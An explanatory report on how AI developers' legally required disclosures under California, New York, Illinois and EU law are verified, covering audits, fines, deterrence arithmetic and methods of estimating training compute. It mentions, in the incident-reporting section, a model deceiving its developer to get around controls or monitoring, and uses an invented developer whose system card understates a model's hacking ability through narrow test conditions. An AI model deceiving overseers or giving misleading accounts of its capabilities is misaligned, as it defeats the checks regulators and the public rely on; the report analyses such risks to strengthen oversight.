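# How AI developers' required reports are checked, and whether anyone uses them

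## What AI developers must report, and to whom

A company that develops an artificial intelligence model knows things about it that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how much computing power the training took, what data went in, which dangerous tasks the model managed in testing, and what has gone wrong since release. For years each company decided for itself how much of this to publish, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of it. A *required report* is any document about its own models that such a law makes a developer publish or give to an authority. The developer writes the report itself, which raises the questions of who checks that it is true and whether its intended readers read it and act on it.

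When California's legislators passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, they acknowledged in its findings that the major AI developers already published safety documents voluntarily. But they found that the reporting was uneven and some companies provided too little, so they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to the government and the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislators later repeated the passage almost word for word.

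### Where the laws stand

Of the five laws, three were in force in October 2026 and two were due to start in January 2027. Both Californian laws took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)* and *Generative artificial intelligence training data transparency bill (AB 2013)*. Assembly Bill 2013 deals only with training data, and AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) contains the text of the law.

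New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes, though some of its duties begin later. From that day, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file that names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. In 2028, it must also begin publishing a *safety framework*, its account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and undergoing yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts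 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks the audits first among the law's differences from those of California and New York.

The Illinois act gives no separate date for reports on new models, so on its wording they start in 2027. For the first year, those reports must summarise risk assessments that the developer conducted under a framework Illinois does not yet require. This gap may matter little in practice, because SB 53 already requires large developers to have such a framework.

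The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and are often built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that these duties apply from 2 August 2025 and that the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A provider that does not sign it should tell the AI Office, the Commission body that receives providers' documents, how it intends to comply instead.

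### Compute as a threshold and as a figure

Four of the five laws use *training compute* to help decide who must report. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* examines this choice at length.

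SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York and Illinois copied the definition. All three states also define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must provide a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a short report at release, giving the company's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

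European thresholds are lower. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats this only as an indicator. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that exceeds the threshold but doesn't count as general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech well. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market (European Commission, 2025). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to reach it. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission but has no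 obligations to California under SB 53.

Of the five laws, only the EU's requires developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. The provider must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. It must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. It does not have to publish the documentation, and *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general purpose AI models* shows that the authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 use compute only as a threshold, so a developer that exceeds 10^26 operations does not have to disclose by how much.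 AB 2013 does not mention compute. None of the five laws therefore requires a developer to tell the public how much compute it used to train a model.

As a result, if a company releases a model and publishes no report, an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law or stayed under the threshold. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which developers the definitions cover.

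| Law | Who must report | What the public can read | What goes to an authority or a customer | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A report at or before each release; a safety framework | Office of Emergency Services: critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
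| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use, whatever their size | Documentation of training data, before each release | Nothing | 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53, for models with a presence in New York | As in SB 53 | New office in the Department of Financial Services: incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries, normally every three months; a disclosure statement every two years | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
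| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | A report at or before each release; from 2028 a safety framework and a redacted audit report | Illinois Emergency Management Agency: incidents within 72 hours (also to the Attorney General); internal-use summaries, normally every three months; a disclosure statement every year | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, with 10^23 FLOP as an indicator | A summary of training data | AI Office and national authorities, on request: technical documentation, including training compute. Business customers: information for building on the model | 2 August 2025 | Taylor Wessing |
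| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | As in the row above | AI Office: notification; serious incidents; from signatories of the Code, a safety framework and a Model Report | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |

### What the documents contain

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. This is the document most people will come across. Many developers already published a "model card" or "system card" with each release, describing the model and the tests they ran on it, and the act lets such a card serve as the report. A large developer must also write a safety framework covering ten topics, including what thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased models against theft and how it manages risk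 from its own internal use. New York's version of this duty is slightly stricter on paper, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten topics, while in California they must describe how they "approach" them.

The most important content of a transparency report is its *safety results*, the reported figures or findings from tests of a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards. For example, a developer might give a model a set of hacking exercises, count how many it completes and compare the score with a threshold in its safety framework. The score means little unless the reader also knows which version of the model the testers used, whether they had switched off its safeguards, how many attempts they allowed and what tools the model had. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and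 the other steps the developer took under its framework. It does not mention the test details above, and the developer decides how long and precise the summaries are. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

Developers may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

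Incident reports go only to the authorities. SB 53 requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and it defines the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The last category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

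California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. All three states require developers to disclose an incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can file incident reports too, but the states only have to review those from developers.

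All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, along with the summaries of risk from internal use. California's legislators justified this by saying that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each state will instead release an annual document with anonymous, aggregated information for its governor and legislature. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

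AB 2013 requires a developer to post twelve items about its training data on its website, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information, when it collected the data and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers generative systems released since the start of 2022, except some for security, aviation and defence. It requires little precision, since developers may give the number of data points in general ranges and, on copyright, need only say whether the datasets include any protected material. The EU also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a training-data summary. INNOQ's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* notes that open-source models are exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

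### Who the documents are for

An *intended reader* is a person or body that legislators expect to use a report, and each document has different ones. SB 53's findings list both government and the public as readers of developers' reports, but don't specify which members of the public would read a technical document. Incident reports are for officials, who are supposed to monitor, assess and respond to emerging dangers. AB 2013's documentation is meant for consumers, who would use it to compare competing systems, according to a legislative analysis cited in Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Its items on ownership and copyright look more useful to rights holders, such as authors and publishers, who want to know whether a developer used their work.

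The EU more clearly separates the technical documentation meant for regulators from the information meant for business customers that build the model into their own products. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information for customers, which covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, methods of distribution and interaction with other hardware and software. These customers have a practical reason to read it, since they need to understand the model to meet their own obligations under the Act.

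A report may reach its intended reader through an *intermediary*, such as a journalist, researcher, campaign group or rating body, that reads it and passes on what matters.

### Four tests of a report

Whether a required report does its job comes down to four tests:

1. Did the developer file it?
2. Is it accurate?
3. Did an intended reader, or an intermediary, read it?
4. Did anyone act on it?

Each test needs different evidence. Anyone can check online whether a public report was filed, provided they know the developer had to file one. Checking its accuracy requires evidence from outside the report. Download records, questions from officials and quotations in the press are evidence that people read it. Whether anyone acted on it is the hardest to establish, because a customer who reads a report and then buys the model might have bought it anyway. A report can also fail one test and pass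 a later one. Customers can read a false report, believe it and act on it, and they may be worse off than if nobody had read it.

Larkfield, an invented company, has $2 billion in revenue and a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. When it releases the model, it posts a 180-page system card that contains every item SB 53 requires. The card reports that the model completed 11 of 60 hacking exercises, below the company's threshold of 20. But the testers used a version from six weeks before release and stopped each attempt after ten minutes. With an hour per exercise, the released model completes 34. Nobody outside the company has the exercises, so nobody finds this out. Over the following months, nearly all visits to the page come from automated crawlers. An official saves the file but doesn't read it, and a hospital chain chooses the model on price. Regulators ask no questions,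 customers don't change their plans, and Larkfield doesn't change its safeguards.

*Verification*, or checking a company's reported statements against evidence the company did not select, might have caught the false impression. Here, it could have meant rerunning the exercises on the released model, with time limits set by someone other than Larkfield. Reading the system card closely would not have been enough, because the card was internally consistent.

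Larkfield could also have paid an outside firm to look at the card before publication. How useful that would be to a reader depends on the firm's role. A *consultant* is paid to help a developer prepare or review a report and gives no independent opinion to others. An *auditor* is an independent party that judges the report against stated criteria so that others can rely on it. The same firm might offer both services, and the developer would probably pay for both. Illinois therefore bars any financial interest between the developer and the auditor for its audits, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

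## What the laws say about who checks the reports

Of the five laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, and that duty doesn't begin until 2028. Under the others, officials may look into a report if something prompts them to, and developers may choose to hire an auditor. The laws also differ widely in what they let authorities demand and in how large the penalties for false statements can be.

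Larkfield's score of 11 out of 60 hacking exercises, from tests with a ten-minute limit, is a useful case to follow through these laws.

### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer such as Larkfield also may not misstate whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only large developers face penalties, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a prohibited statement, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

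Nobody has to check Larkfield's figure. SB 53 sets up no inspections and gives no agency a specific power to request test records. The attorney general could use the office's general powers to demand the records in an investigation, but would need some reason to suspect this figure in this system card.

Even then, the case would be hard to win. The model did complete 11 exercises under the conditions the testers chose, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish those conditions. The attorney general would have to argue that the figure misled readers about the released model, while Larkfield would reply that its staff reported the test in good faith. If Larkfield had promised in its framework to test the version it releases, the case would be simpler, because the company would have violated that framework.

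The attorney general would probably be most likely to hear about the test from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engineer who set the ten-minute limit would probably qualify for protection, but a contractor who ran the exercises would not. In November 2026, the state's advisers recommended extending protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

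AB 2013, California's training-data law, doesn't specify who enforces it or set a penalty. Anyone challenging a false statement about training data would have to rely on a more general law, such as the state's unfair competition law.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with particular expertise in AI risk, called *Independent Verification Organizations* (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out any requirement to engage an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate a model in California.

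From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor registers by giving the agency its contact details, the laws under which it audits and a description of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but it doesn't have to test whether the methods work.

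Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Legislators had considered definitions that focused more on the model itself. One draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether an AI system or model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Another, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the enacted definition, an auditor could confirm that Larkfield has a procedure for testing hacking ability and followed it, without rerunning any of the exercises. A more thorough auditor might rerun some of them, but the definition doesn't require it.

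AB 1405's independence rules would stop some obvious conflicts of interest:

- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the developer.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
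- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on it.

Earlier versions of the last rule would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with a developer within days of finishing a favourable report on it. Licensed accountants and accounting firms instead follow their profession's existing independence standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

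The audit report could be informative, because the auditor must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access to evidence. An outside reader of a thorough report on Larkfield might learn about the ten-minute limit. But the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years, which would help an investigator who already knew to ask for them.

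Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the auditor to the attorney general or remove it from the register, after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them.

The agency also checks whether IVOs are competent. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and the agency must consider its technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates but can't let payment depend on the result. The agency must set procedures for suspending IVOs for failings such as misstatements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant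 changes in governance or funding, but doesn't have to include what it found about any particular developer.

Since audits are voluntary, whether developers use them depends partly on what they gain. One early draft of SB 813 made certification by an approved private body an affirmative defence, so a developer could escape liability for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators dropped the presumption too, and under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

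A legal guide published by Mondaq calls the meaning of that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This seems a weak incentive, because the developer pays for the audit, gets an uncertain benefit in court and risks creating a written list of deficiencies that an injured person's lawyers could ask to see. A developer that expects a clean result has more reason to commission an audit than one that suspects a problem.

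Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought two of the agency's deadlines forward. SB 813 had given it until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 had given it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. Auditors can therefore register before 2029, but working without registration doesn't become unlawful until then.

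The order also asked the agency to consult national experts on stronger measures. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), these included placing an IVO inside each frontier company's labs and verifying the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that an IVO considers adequate. The second measure would affect Larkfield most directly, because an IVO would have to approve the standard for checking its system card.

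### New York and Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires no independent audit and lets the attorney general sue a large developer that makes a false statement or fails to file. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the job of reading developers' reports, but reading Larkfield's system card wouldn't show how the released model performs with more time.

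Illinois is the exception, as Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. As written, its ban on any financial interest between developer and auditor is broader than California's rule, which covers only interests likely to impair objectivity. The public will also be able to read a redacted audit report, whereas AB 1405 lets the developer keep its copy private.

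An Illinois auditor who examined Larkfield's test records might notice the short time limit and the older version of the model, but one who mostly reviewed policies and interviewed managers might miss them. The audits are also annual, and developers often release models more frequently, so customers could use a model for months, or move on to its successor, before an auditor looked at the original results.

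### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers to check a report. It can ask a provider for the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act. It could therefore ask Larkfield for the logs of all 60 exercises, along with the time limits and the model version.

The AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the information isn't enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts could then rerun the hacking exercises on the released model and allow an hour for each. This comes closest to verification of all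 the checks in the five laws, because the Commission chooses the evidence.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, or for refusing access to a model. It can therefore penalise a misleading answer to a formal request without proving that the provider broke any other duty. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

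The EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to check any particular report. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, but they can use their own staff to do it.

The Code of Practice goes further and commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with the fewest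 safeguards.

These rules would give Larkfield's figure a real test if the company signed the Code and found an evaluator. But Larkfield would choose the evaluator for the first round and decide who qualified for access after release.

### Voluntary checks by the US government

US federal law adds no compulsory check. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, lets developers give government agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or approval. The arrangement also covers only part of what a transparency report contains, because the classified tests that determine which models qualify concern cybersecurity.

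The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body best placed to test models. It had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't compare its test results with a system card. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about political influence on its findings.

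On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disagreed with its auditor could stop using one.

Congress may change these rules. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would impose transparency duties, require third-party audits, and block state laws about AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, federal law might require developers to be audited and free them from some of their duties to California, New York and Illinois.

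### How large a fine has to be

An invented example shows why the size of a fine matters. A company with annual turnover of $20 billion can gain $20 million by publishing a false safety result, perhaps because it avoids delaying a release. For simplicity, the company keeps the money even if an authority discovers the false result, and it cares only about the average financial outcome.

Let *G* be the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the probability that the authority detects the false report and imposes the fine. The expected fine is *p* × *F*, so lying stops being profitable only when *p* is greater than *G* / *F*.

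With a $1 million fine, *G* / *F* is 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the company, which would pay $1 million and keep $19 million. With a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million, *G* / *F* is about 0.033, so the company would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above about 3.3%.

A company that gets caught may also lose customers, staff or investors. If *R* is the value of this reputational loss, the condition becomes *p* > *G* / (*F* + *R*). The last column below assumes *R* is $100 million.

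| Invented case, with a gain of $20 million | Fine | Detection needed, fine alone | Detection needed, with $100 million in lost reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at SB 53's maximum | $1 million | Impossible | 19.8% |
| One repeat violation at the RAISE Act's maximum | $3 million | Impossible | 19.4% |
| AI Act maximum, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Under the two state laws, reputation provides almost all of the deterrence. In the SB 53 case, even a company that was certain to be caught would profit from lying unless the damage to its reputation cost it more than $19 million. That loss depends on people hearing about the false report and caring about it, so a hospital chain that buys on price and never reads the news about Larkfield adds nothing to *R*.

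The contrast may be less sharp in court than the example suggests. SB 53's limit applies to each violation, so 21 separate violations could bring the maximum to $21 million, though it isn't clear how a judge would count one figure repeated across several documents. A company may also face other lawsuits, as OpenAI does in the case California's attorney general brought in November 2026. In Europe, 3% is the maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, the fine would be $60 million and the chance of detection would have to exceed 33%. Larkfield, with turnover of $2 billion, would face the same 33% threshold even at the full 3%.

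Audits and fines also depend on each other to deter lying. If audits raised the chance of detection from 2% to 10%, the expected fine in the SB 53 case would rise from $20,000 to $100,000, still far below a $20 million gain. With the $600 million fine, it would rise from $12 million to $60 million, enough to make lying unprofitable. California could therefore require audits and still need larger fines, unless exposure by an auditor seriously damaged a company's reputation. The EU already has large fines, but they deter only if companies think the Commission might look.

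### Whether reporting should come first

California chose to require reports before it required anyone to verify them. This approach stems from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned and a group of academics published in June 2025. The report advocated a "trust but verify" approach. *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a summary by lawyers published on Mondaq, predicted that the state would start with transparency and reporting, then add third-party evaluation and eventually broader regulation.

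Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues make the fullest case for this order in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026). They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules, including rules about verification.

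This is a reasonable argument for not fixing every detail of an audit in 2025, when there was little agreement on how to test frontier models. Its weakness is that the evidence comes from the companies. A legislator who relied on Larkfield's system card would conclude that the model was well below a worrying level of hacking ability and might see less need for stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach also empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, though they accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 gives those bodies few specific tools for verifying the claims.

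Some of the people behind this approach have since moved to organisations it affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another member of Carnegie's writing group works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses all three moves. They are relevant to a report about how far to trust AI companies, though they don't undermine the argument.

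Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and will probably reach only egregious cases. Such enforcement would probably miss a case like Larkfield's system card. The card contains no invented numbers and nobody has been hurt, so a journalist or prosecutor would have little to notice.

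ARI supports its case by quoting the California Report itself, which says that "transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent verification of industry claims. Both sides therefore agree that someone should verify the reports, but they disagree about whether a law without verification is good enough in the meantime. ARI was writing about a possible federal law, which it thought would be much harder to amend than SB 53. Its objection is therefore stronger for Congress than for California, where legislators passed two laws on auditors within a year.

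Its second objection is that SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still have promised very little. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The final act follows SB 53 much more closely. This objection also complicates the demand for audits, because an auditor may truthfully report that a developer complies with a weak framework.

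Auditors may also be given too little access. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had only limited access for a 2024 evaluation. If the law required an audit but let the developer decide what the auditor could see, Larkfield might show its auditor only the ten-minute tests it had already published.

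### California's recommendations of November 2026

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the 85-page response to Newsom's executive order, addresses most of these objections. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

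IVOs would need a licence, and they would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). An IVO, rather than Larkfield, would design the hacking test, and the state would see the full result even if the company didn't want to publish it.

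The experts also looked at who hires the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. A ban on payment by result doesn't remove this pressure, because an auditor can still lose the next contract. The experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, CalMatters reports. It could also revoke the licences of auditors that weren't independent or competent enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that auditors assess risks accurately and don't engage in "regulatory theater".

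Other proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also let state officials order a company to shut down a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The company could challenge the order in court.

The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise leaves open whether he will also require audits.

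## Technical tests of reported compute, safety results and training data

An outsider who knows a few facts about a model can estimate its training compute, though often too roughly to tell whether it passed a legal threshold. To check a safety result, an outsider has to rerun the test, which takes access to the model and details that the state laws don't specifically require developers to publish. Training data is the hardest of the three to check, because the finished model provides too little evidence to confirm most of what a developer writes about it.

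### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

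training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Ashdown, another invented company, trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for other calculations to finish. Ashdown ran 20,000 chips for 52 days, or about 4.5 million seconds. Each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation was 40%. The product of these figures is again 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

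*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The first works well even in its simplest form. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta published, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a fuller calculation that includes the extra computation that long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25.

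A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count towards its compute, so an estimate based on the total number of parameters can be far too high. If Ashdown used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An outsider who knew only the total would put the model above that threshold.

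The second method's main weakness is utilisation, which developers often don't disclose. If an outsider knows Ashdown's chips and dates but can only guess that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the estimate runs from 2.7 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is precise enough here, because the whole range lies above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the three states' threshold of 10^26. The same 25% margin matters much more near a threshold. An estimate of 9 × 10^25 would run from 6.75 × 10^25 to 1.125 × 10^26, which is too wide a range to determine whether SB 53 applies.

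The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. A provider must document its assumptions and give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith after using 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Whether a model reaches a compute threshold can depend on the chip utilisation assumed. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer of an image generator reports 200,000 hours of chip time. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates about 10^23 FLOP, the level at which a model probably counts as general-purpose. At 30% utilisation, the same chip time gives 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below that level.

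Developers also have to decide which operations to count. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose output it uses to teach a smaller one. SB 53 has no such list, so two honest developers could give different totals for the same work.

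### Estimates from public information

None of the five laws makes developers publish their training compute, so most public figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a widely used database of them and explains its approach in *Estimation*. When a developer doesn't report a total, Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and data. If it can't, it estimates compute from details of the hardware, and if those are missing too, it may infer compute from test scores.

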